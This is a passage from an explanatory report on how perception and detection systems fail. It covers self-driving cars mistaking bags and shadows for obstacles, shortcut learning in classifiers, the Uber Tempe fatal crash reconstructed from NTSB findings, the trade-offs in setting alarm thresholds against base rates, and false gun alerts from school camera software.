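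None of these sensors measures weight or stiffness, which largely determine whether an object is safe to hit. A granite boulder 30 centimetres across weighs nearly 40 kilograms, while a carrier bag puffed up with air can have almost the same outline and weigh a few grams. In good light, colour and texture would distinguish the boulder from the bag, but not a bag full of air from a bag with a brick in it.

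Human drivers often judge weight from movement, since a bag that drifts and flattens in the wind can't be heavy. According to an interview published by the Technion, an Israeli technology institute, people understand that a flying bag is no reason to swerve into the next lane, but computers still fail to make such distinctions. Software can use movement too, but only if it follows the object over several moments instead of classifying one image at a time. Movement can also mislead software, because a bag that crosses the road in quick, irregular bursts moves somewhat like an animal. It could plausibly be mistaken for a deer, even without a documented case.

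If designers taught a car to disregard thin, light-looking objects, it would also disregard some dangerous ones. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 of its robotaxis because the cars could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. A chain across a driveway may return even fewer lidar points than a bag.

Some newer perception software also produces an occupancy grid. It divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that something fills each one. The grid can include objects that are not on the classifier's list, so the software no longer has to label a bag as a rock for the car to avoid it. The car may still brake or swerve for the bag, though, because the bag occupies space.

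### What makers have reported since

It is hard to learn from companies how often their cars misidentify harmless objects. California requires companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, in which the system gives up control or the test driver takes it. Consumer Watchdog's *The Most Common Reasons Real Drivers Seize Control* describes a report in which Google attributed 119 disengagements to "perception discrepancies", meaning the car had not correctly identified an object. Google's example was an overhanging branch that a car mistook for an obstacle.

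Other companies' reports are hard to compare with Google's. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, points out that "perception discrepancy" was the most common reason companies gave but has no clear agreed meaning. The parts maker Valeo described a similar error as "false detection of object". A reader cannot tell from either phrase whether the car reacted to a bag, a branch or nothing.

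Later reports are no more informative. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined those from 2022 and 2023 and found that companies gave distinct descriptions of disengagements in only 4 percent of them. On average, human drivers started 86 percent of the disengagements, sometimes only as a precaution. When a driver takes over early, no one can learn what the car would have done.

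Most of the specific examples therefore come from journalists and outside testers. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Self-Driving Cars Can Handle Neither Rain nor Sleet nor Snow* reports that snow and seagulls were among the biggest obstacles in Boston, where NuTonomy was testing its cars. Quartz's *Seagulls* describes a test in which a Tesla Model 3 braked needlessly 12 times in 180 miles, seven of them for tree shadows. A shadow has no solid surface of its own for lidar or radar to detect, so adding a second kind of sensor could help with shadows in a way that it couldn't with a bag.

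Cars also make the opposite mistake, sometimes failing to react to real animals. Popular Science's *Why are 'driverless' cars still hitting things?* describes dashcam footage in which a Model 3 appears to drive through a deer standing in the road. The owner said Tesla's driver-assistance software was on and the car neither braked nor steered away. Tuning the car to ignore more bags and shadows might make this kind of miss more likely.

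These examples don't show that a robotaxi in 2026 would still mistake a bag for a rock, because many of them are years old and a modern vision-language model can usually name a plastic bag in a clear photograph. But Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, so a car may have to react before the model identifies the object.

### Huskies, snow and tanks

A classifier can also mislabel an object when the right label is on its list. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier gives the right labels for the training examples, regardless of which patterns it uses to do so. If something in the background predicts the label more easily than the object does, the classifier will tend to rely on the background. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

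The usual illustration is a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately made this classifier bad for an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, to find out whether people would notice. Haug and colleagues, who took the story from a TEDx talk, wrongly present the mistake as an accident.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on 20 pictures, which they chose so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then ran it on 60 more. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

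The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier got a husky in snow and a wolf without snow wrong. Ten of the students said they trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned that it might be using snow.

The students then looked at explanations from a method called LIME. LIME hides different patches of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate which patches mattered most. For the misclassified husky, those patches were snow. Afterwards, only three students still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

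The experiment suggests that people with relevant training can look at a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time, see two revealing mistakes, and still miss the problem. The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. Because the researchers planted the shortcut, the experiment does not measure how often shortcuts arise by accident.

Ordinary testing can also miss this problem, because developers usually test a classifier on a portion of the data they collected for building it. The web page for *LIME* explains that the way people gather data can introduce correlations that don't exist in the real world. If every wolf in a collection stands in snow, the wolves in the test portion do too, and a classifier that detects snow instead of wolves will score very well.

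An older story has the same moral, although Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects many versions, concludes that it probably never happened. Army researchers train a neural network to find tanks among trees, and it seems to work perfectly. Then somebody notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognize the weather. In some versions it learned the time of day instead, and in another it learned a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. A 1992 version quoted in jefftk's *Detecting Tanks* already calls the story a "legend".

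Gwern thinks the tank story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s. If so, his suggestion about what might have gone wrong was later retold as fact. Gwern accepts that biased training data is a real problem but thinks the story exaggerates it. Accounts of the husky experiment seem to be changing in the same way. Gwern found a 2017 article that retold the experiment as an accident, and joked that students might be learning that version as history in another 25 years. An engineering journal printed the accident version in 2022.

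### The Air Force's target recogniser

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described how an experimental target-recognition program failed in a test. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his account, which gives few details. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for multiple missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data.

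The 90 percent in the headline was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong". A classifier is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns 90 percent probability, about 90 percent are right. The softmax formula does not ensure this. In the plastic bag example, doubling all three scores raises the probability of "rock" from 0.86 to 0.98 without changing the order of the labels or adding any evidence. Training may produce scores of about the right size for images like the training images, but there is no reason to expect the same for images from a different sensor.

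The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, and Simpson's account doesn't separate their effects, though retellings often blame the angle alone. The account also gives neither the number of images nor the list of possible labels, so it's hard to know how bad 25 percent was. With four equally common labels, random guessing would also average 25 percent.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, calls this inability to cope with conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions "brittleness." She told Defense One that it arises when too much of the data comes from one vantage point. The Air Force can't send people out to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles the way a car company can with pedestrians, and it may have plenty of images from overhead but very few from any other angle. Developers increasingly fill such gaps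 with artificial images generated from real ones. These can add new angles, but they can be no more accurate than their makers' knowledge of how a missile looks from those angles.

*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, expresses relatively little concern about classifiers that identify enemy vehicles. It argues that operators may be unsure at the time whether an identification is correct, but can in principle verify it and retrain the model if it was wrong. That is reasonable for reconnaissance, where an analyst can compare the result with other images. It is less reassuring if the classifier helps to aim a weapon, because the check may come after the strike. An operator who reads "90 percent" on the screen also has little reason to check.

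### The packing robot

Much simpler machines can also fail because they allow for too few kinds of object. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea, killed a man in his forties who worked for a robotics company. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man was inspecting its sensor when the arm grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. The BBC, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reported that the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables.

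A police official disputed this, telling the Associated Press that the machine was not sophisticated enough to confuse a person with a box. Its sensors identified boxes, and security footage indicated that the man had moved near the machine holding a box, which probably triggered the arm.

If the police were right, the robot correctly detected a box but not the person holding it. An operator with only that information would also have told the arm to pick up the box, so this would still be a perception failure. It would stem from the specification, because the design apparently made no provision for detecting people. Many factories guard robots with light curtains, rows of beams that stop the machine when anything breaks them. Under either explanation, a working light curtain could have prevented the death without having to distinguish people from boxes, if it stayed on during the inspection.

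## Tracking and prediction: how Uber's test car failed to foresee a pedestrian's path

A car travelling at 45 mph needs more than 20 metres to stop, even with the brakes fully on, so it has to predict where the people around it will be a few seconds later. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car detected her more than five seconds before reaching her, but its software kept predicting the wrong path for her. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

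The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. A safety operator sat alone at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had computed. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software worked, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also examines the operator and the company.

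### Class, goal and predicted path

When the sensors detected an object, the software calculated its speed and heading and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown). The class usually determined the object's goal, meaning where the software assumed such an object would be heading. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane. The software combined the goal with the record of where the object had been, called its tracking history, to generate several possible paths. If one of them crossed the test car's path, the car changed its plan or took emergency action.

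Goals are useful because past movement can be a poor guide to where a road user will go next. A car approaching a bend has been going straight, but it will follow the bend. The software in Tempe failed because of how it handled objects that it had misclassified or given no goal.

When Uber's software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's tracking history. If it relabelled a vehicle as a bicycle, for example, it treated the bicycle as an object that had just appeared. The NTSB doesn't explain why Uber chose this rule. One plausible reason is that a new label can mean the software has confused two nearby objects, and the old positions may belong to the other one.

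The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", since there is no way to know where an unidentified object is heading. It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. An "other" label can keep a classifier from mistaking a plastic bag for a rock, but in this design it also made the software disregard the object's motion.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

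### The last 5.6 seconds

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. According to the NTSB's timeline, the first label came from the radar and every later one from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
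| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. Neither path crossed the car's. The car slowed slightly at 1.5 seconds for a right turn on its planned route, not in response to her.

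The pedestrian entered the left lane about 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later. The left lane is 13.6 feet wide, so she was walking at a little under 6 feet per second, a brisk pace. If the software had just extended her movement in a straight line, it could have predicted that she would enter the car's lane while the car was still about 74 metres away.

Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough to predict Herzberg's path. The software classified her as a bicycle from 2.6 seconds before impact until 1.5 seconds before, so it had about a second of history to use. She walked some 6 feet sideways in that time, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the assumed goal of a cyclist than to her observed movement.

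The static label also produced a bad plan for avoiding Herzberg. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around the object. She was walking from left to right, so the car would have steered towards where she was heading. Within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

The software represented the pedestrian as an object standing still or moving along the next lane, and a competent driver with only that information would also have kept going. The first four seconds were therefore a perception failure. But the lidar and radar had both detected her, so the failure resulted largely from rules that Uber's engineers had written for handling labels.

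### How much room the car needed

Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), though the police found that the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³).

A speed of 44 mph is 19.7 metres per second. If the car could brake at 7 m/s² from the first instant, the sum would be:

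stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.7² ÷ 14 ≈ 28 metres

At 19.7 metres per second, a car covers 28 metres in 1.4 seconds. To stop before reaching Herzberg, the car would have had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact.

With the jerk limit, the brakes needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The car would travel about 25 metres in that time and slow only to 14.8 metres per second. It would then need another 16 metres to stop, for a total of about 41 metres, or 2.1 seconds of travel at the original speed.

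The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. That was too late to stop within Uber's deceleration limit, even without its jerk limit. The last chance to stop within both limits came about 2.1 seconds before impact, while the software was still predicting that a cyclist would ride along the next lane. But the car may not have needed to stop completely, because Herzberg was moving and slowing down might have given her time to get clear.

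### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding its limits on braking or jerk. In an emergency, the software held back any planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

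After the one-second wait, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but it did not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The design therefore withheld hard braking in the worst emergencies, and the wait made it more likely that a collision would be unavoidable. In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the wait.

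By this point the software had placed a bicycle in the car's path, and any competent driver with that information would have braked. The failure in the last second was therefore in the system's specification.

Action suppression, the one-second wait before braking, may not alone have made much difference to the impact speed. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the original jerk limit, which restricted how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Braking from the same moment under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

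The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the variations the car slowed enough for her to get across. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

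Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the company had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, an independent British organisation, found some support for that result when it re-created the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### The safety operator

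Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the car did not alert her when action suppression began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

She was also not watching the road. Phone records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and video showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

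The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. People are bad at watching for rare failures and tend to get worse as a system becomes more reliable, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber had made this harder to catch by reducing each car's crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, and its supervisors seldom reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators. In the reviews they did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones.

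The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, which were inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

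This ranking seems generous to Uber. The operator broke a clear rule, and she would probably have prevented the crash if she had been paying attention. But Uber designed the car to rely on a person when it would not brake hard, and lapses of attention are a predictable result of that design. The legal consequences were also uneven. Prosecutors charged the operator, while Uber escaped all liability, according to Green in *Death By Uber 1*.

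### What Uber already knew about jaywalkers

Haug and colleagues classify the crash as an overlooked known, because any driving expert would know that cars meet pedestrians. Uber's own experience is stronger evidence that the hazard was known. Its operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers, and they told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber's cars had also covered the route of the crash about 50,000 times. Yet Uber's developers had not provided for jaywalkers in the prediction software, even though its operator training covered them.

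Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, objected to calling the crash an accident because accidents are unforeseeable and this sequence of events was predictable. Uber may have done more than overlook the danger, since it knew its software was unfinished and relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not yet do.

### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018. By then, its software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber had removed action suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even when that could only soften an impact, not prevent it. It had also worked with Volvo to keep the factory-fitted emergency braking on, which required changing the frequency of Uber's radars. Each car again carried two people,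 and a new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and correctly predicted that she would cross. The car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her.

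The simulation suggests that the original sensors had supplied enough information to prevent the crash. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers had strong reason to study. The software also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. But at the time it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, while the original worry concerned cars travelling at up to 45 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 25 mph needs only about 9 metres to stop, so it less often has to brake hard for something far ahead.

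### The story of the clashing sensors

Several explanations of the crash don't match the investigation. Haug and colleagues write that the car killed Herzberg "because of a clash between three sensors" (radar, lidar and a camera). Their source, an NPR news story that KPBS (2019) also carried, says the car had "a fusion" of three sensor systems for detecting objects and determining their paths. In engineering, sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors, so the phrase described the car's normal design, not a conflict within it.

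The radar and lidar gave Herzberg different labels at first, but the labels that kept changing after that all came from the lidar. Uber later changed how its software combined sensor data. The sensors had detected her in time, and the system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. KQED's *NTSB* reported in 2018 that the preliminary investigation had already found no faults or diagnostic messages.

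An earlier explanation came from a leak to the technology publication The Information, which Templeton quotes in *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* (2018). According to the leak, Uber had tuned its software too far towards ignoring harmless objects, such as floating plastic bags. Uber did worry about false alarms, and that worry led to action suppression. But the software kept tracking Herzberg and predicted the wrong path, and nothing in the NTSB's timeline suggests that it dismissed her as a harmless object.

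IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* is much more accurate, but it says that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The *Vehicle Automation Report* is ambiguous and can be read that way. The final report says more clearly that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing in the middle of a block.

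Haug and colleagues use the supposed clash to argue for loosely connected systems, whose parts work independently and create fewer combinations to test. They may be right in general, but the Tempe crash is poor evidence for their argument because the harmful connection was between an object's label and its tracking history. A car with only lidar could have failed in the same way.

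## Deciding whether to act on a detection: thresholds, base rates and human review

Uber's engineers made their car wait a second before braking hard because they expected some of the emergencies it detected to be false alarms. Anyone who designs a system that acts on detections has to make a similar choice. Requiring stronger evidence makes the system less likely to react to things that aren't there, but it can also make it react too late or not at all.

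### Why fewer false alarms mean more misses

A detector usually gives each input a score for how closely it resembles the target and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Real targets tend to score higher than harmless objects, but their scores overlap. A pistol half hidden by a hand may score lower than a phone held at an angle that makes it look like a pistol.

Suppose a school's cameras record 100 guns and 100,000 harmless objects. With the threshold at 0.5, the software flags 95 of the guns and 1,000 of the harmless objects. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false alarms to 50, but the software then flags only 70 guns. The 25 additional guns it misses scored between 0.5 and 0.9, as did 950 harmless objects. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better detector or more information.

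The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If p is the probability that the target is real, acting on an alarm has an average cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and ignoring it has an average cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore better when:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any probability above 0.1 percent. But how bad a false alarm is depends on the action taken. A 1 percent chance that a student has a gun is a good reason to have somebody look at the picture, but not to send officers with their guns drawn.

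### Why most alarms for rare events are false

A detector's accuracy isn't enough to calculate p. The calculation also needs the base rate, which is how often the target occurs among all the occasions on which the system looks for it. Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the two:

probability that an alarm is real = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

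Sensitivity is the share of real events that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of checks with no real event that set it off anyway.

Suppose that a satellite system checks for missile launches, and there is a launch in one of every million checks. The system detects 99 percent of launches and raises one false alarm per 10,000 checks. The sum is:

0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

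In 100 million checks there are 100 launches, and the system detects 99 of them. The remaining checks produce about 10,000 false alarms. The system is right in 99.99 percent of its checks, but only about 1 percent of its alarms (99 of roughly 10,100) are real.

Such an alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a launch from one in a million to about one in a hundred. But how much to believe it depends heavily on the base rate of nuclear missile attacks, which nobody can measure because no such attack has ever happened. Officers have to judge how likely an attack is and what it would look like, as Petrov did in 1983.

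### When a second sensor helps

Suppose that a ground radar has the same error rates as the satellites, and that the system raises an alarm only when both report a launch. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by the satellites doesn't make a mistake by the radar more likely. The radar will confirm 98 of the 99 launches that the satellites detected, but only one of their 10,000 false alarms. A confirmed alarm is therefore real about 99 percent of the time. But the share of launches that the system misses rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

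This improvement depends almost entirely on independence. Clutter, interference or a software fault might fool both sensors at once, and even a small overlap makes a large difference:

| Share of the satellites' false alarms that also fool the radar | False alarms confirmed | Probability that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 49% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
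| 100% | 10,000 | 1% |

Engineers who tested each sensor separately would find the same false-alarm rate, one in 10,000, in every row. To discover the overlap, they would have to run both sensors together long enough to record the rare times both are wrong at once.

Sensors that work on different physical principles usually share fewer causes of error than sensors of the same kind. Sunlight on clouds might fool two infrared satellites, but it wouldn't fool a radar. Looking again with the same sensor adds much less evidence. A camera may record 30 frames a second, but software that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle in one frame will probably do so in the next.

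### Error rates don't cover what nobody tested

These calculations treat the error rates as known. Engineers estimate them by running a detector on test inputs and counting its mistakes, so the rates apply to inputs like the ones in the test.

Suppose that testers measure one false alarm per million checks. In use, however, one check in 10,000 involves something that the testers left out, and the detector raises an alarm half the time it meets such a thing. Its real false-alarm rate is then:

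(0.9999 × 0.000001) + (0.0001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.000051

The total is 51 false alarms per million checks, about 50 times the measured rate, and 50 of the 51 come from untested inputs. Improving the detector on ordinary inputs would hardly reduce the total.

In some accounts of the 1960 moonrise alarm, the screen showed a certainty of 99.9 percent. An operator can't correct such a figure without knowing how often unforeseen inputs turn up, and the designers don't know that.

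### Cars that brake for nothing

A car on a clear motorway rarely needs to brake hard for an obstacle, so even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms for each real obstacle it detects. When a car brakes with nothing in its way, drivers call it phantom braking.

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating phantom braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It had received 1,182 complaints by the time it closed the case on 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). With duplicates removed, these complaints and Tesla's own records came to 25,900 reports, or roughly one for every 27 cars, and none involved a crash.

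The cars were using cruise control or Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance features. They typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The regulator noted that some of Tesla's data coincided with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing the radar could explain the braking, because radar doesn't detect shadows, but the timing matches only partly and doesn't prove the cause.

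Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake for nothing. Complaints about the Teslas that a regulator investigated for this problem rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by the day the investigation opened. The regulator found that complaints tended to arrive around news coverage, a recall and the opening of the investigation. In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem. Reports later dropped to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

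The regulator closed the case without a recall, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but it did not rule out a defect. Reports fell, which suggests that the updates helped, though some drivers may have stopped reporting. If Tesla reduced phantom braking by raising a threshold, its cars might also have become slower to brake for real obstacles, and complaints about phantom braking would not reveal that.

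Honda's record is worse. NHTSA's investigation of the company concerns automatic emergency braking, which is supposed to act only when a collision is imminent and can brake much harder than cruise control. The investigation began with 278 complaints and covered 1.73 million CR-V and Accord cars, according to NHTSA (2022). In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall request. By then NHTSA had 1,294 complaints, and the combined reports included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. The enlarged investigation covers 2.99 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*.

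These Hondas have both a camera and a radar, so a second sensor doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. The effect depends on how the software combines the two sensors. If either can trigger the brakes on its own, adding the second creates more false alarms.

Honda suggested that some owners did not understand the system's limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Failure to reproduce the braking is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because if the cause is an unusual combination of road, light and traffic, a mechanic with a properly working car will seldom encounter that combination.

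In January 2025, NHTSA also upgraded an investigation of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports excluding duplicates. Late that year, the website CarComplaints still listed the case as pending, with no recall (*Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, 2025). Topalidou (2026) reports in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* that eleven French drivers filed a legal complaint over sudden stops by cars with automatic emergency braking, and that the Transport Ministry was investigating.

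### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

A gun detector in a school has an even rarer target than an emergency-braking system does, and a false alarm can bring armed police. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Software from Omnilert, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged him as possibly holding one.

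Police arrived 19 minutes later. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, an early CNN report by Tsui and Sottile, described officers handcuffing and searching Allen. A lawsuit recounted in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026) alleges that eight officers came, several with their guns drawn, and handcuffed all four boys. The officers found no weapon.

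Several people had already reviewed the alert. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at it first and passed it on. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the school system's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it.

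The cancellation should have ended the matter. Under the school system's procedure, its safety department decided whether to call the police, and other staff received alerts only for their information. But at 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which omitted both the reviewers' decision and the fact that the alert was for a possible gun in a picture.

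Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the principal had missed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and zoomed in. Someone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds. School officials said they had trained administrators in person but could not produce attendance records.

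The false detection was a perception failure, although its exact cause is disputed. The inspector concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, while a company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag. If the hand was the cause, training the software on pictures of crisp packets would do little to fix the problem. The police response was a specification failure, because the alerting procedure had no reliable way to withdraw an alert from everyone who had received it.

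The inspector also found that the software "did not show any bias", because it looks at objects and not at a person's race. But software can make more mistakes about one group even if race is not an input, and testing for this would require comparing its error rates across groups. Allen's grandfather, who suspects racial bias, also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which examining the software could not answer.

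In a lawsuit filed on 17 November 2026, the students allege that the software gave a 90 percent probability that there was a gun (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The system's record gives little reason to read that figure as a 90 percent chance of danger. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it sent to the schools required police notification. If those figures cover the same period, police were needed for fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags. Not all the other flags were mistakes, since some showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

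The school system had connected more than 7,000 cameras, which helps explain why there were so many unnecessary alerts. If the software examined only one picture per second from each camera, it would check about 600 million pictures a day. Even one false alarm per 100 million pictures would produce about six a day, or more than 2,000 a year.

### A clarinet, and a gun that the cameras missed

In December 2025, cameras at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, detected what appeared to be a man in camouflage with a rifle. The school locked down, and an officer searched it and found a student who had been holding a clarinet and was wearing a military costume for a Christmas-themed day. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), trained employees of ZeroEyes, the company that runs the system, review every alert before sending it.

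Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error, saying the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle. He said that school officials and police want an alert if reviewers have "a fraction of a doubt". That policy is reasonable if a missed gun is far worse than a needless lockdown. But a false alarm frightens children and sends armed officers looking for a gunman, and repeated false alarms may teach people to respond slowly to a real one.

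Other schools have had similar trouble. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* records another Omnilert alert in Baltimore County, at Parkville High School, where police searched and found no gun. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off a different detector, Wi-AI, after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Hempfield was one of several schools helping to train it.

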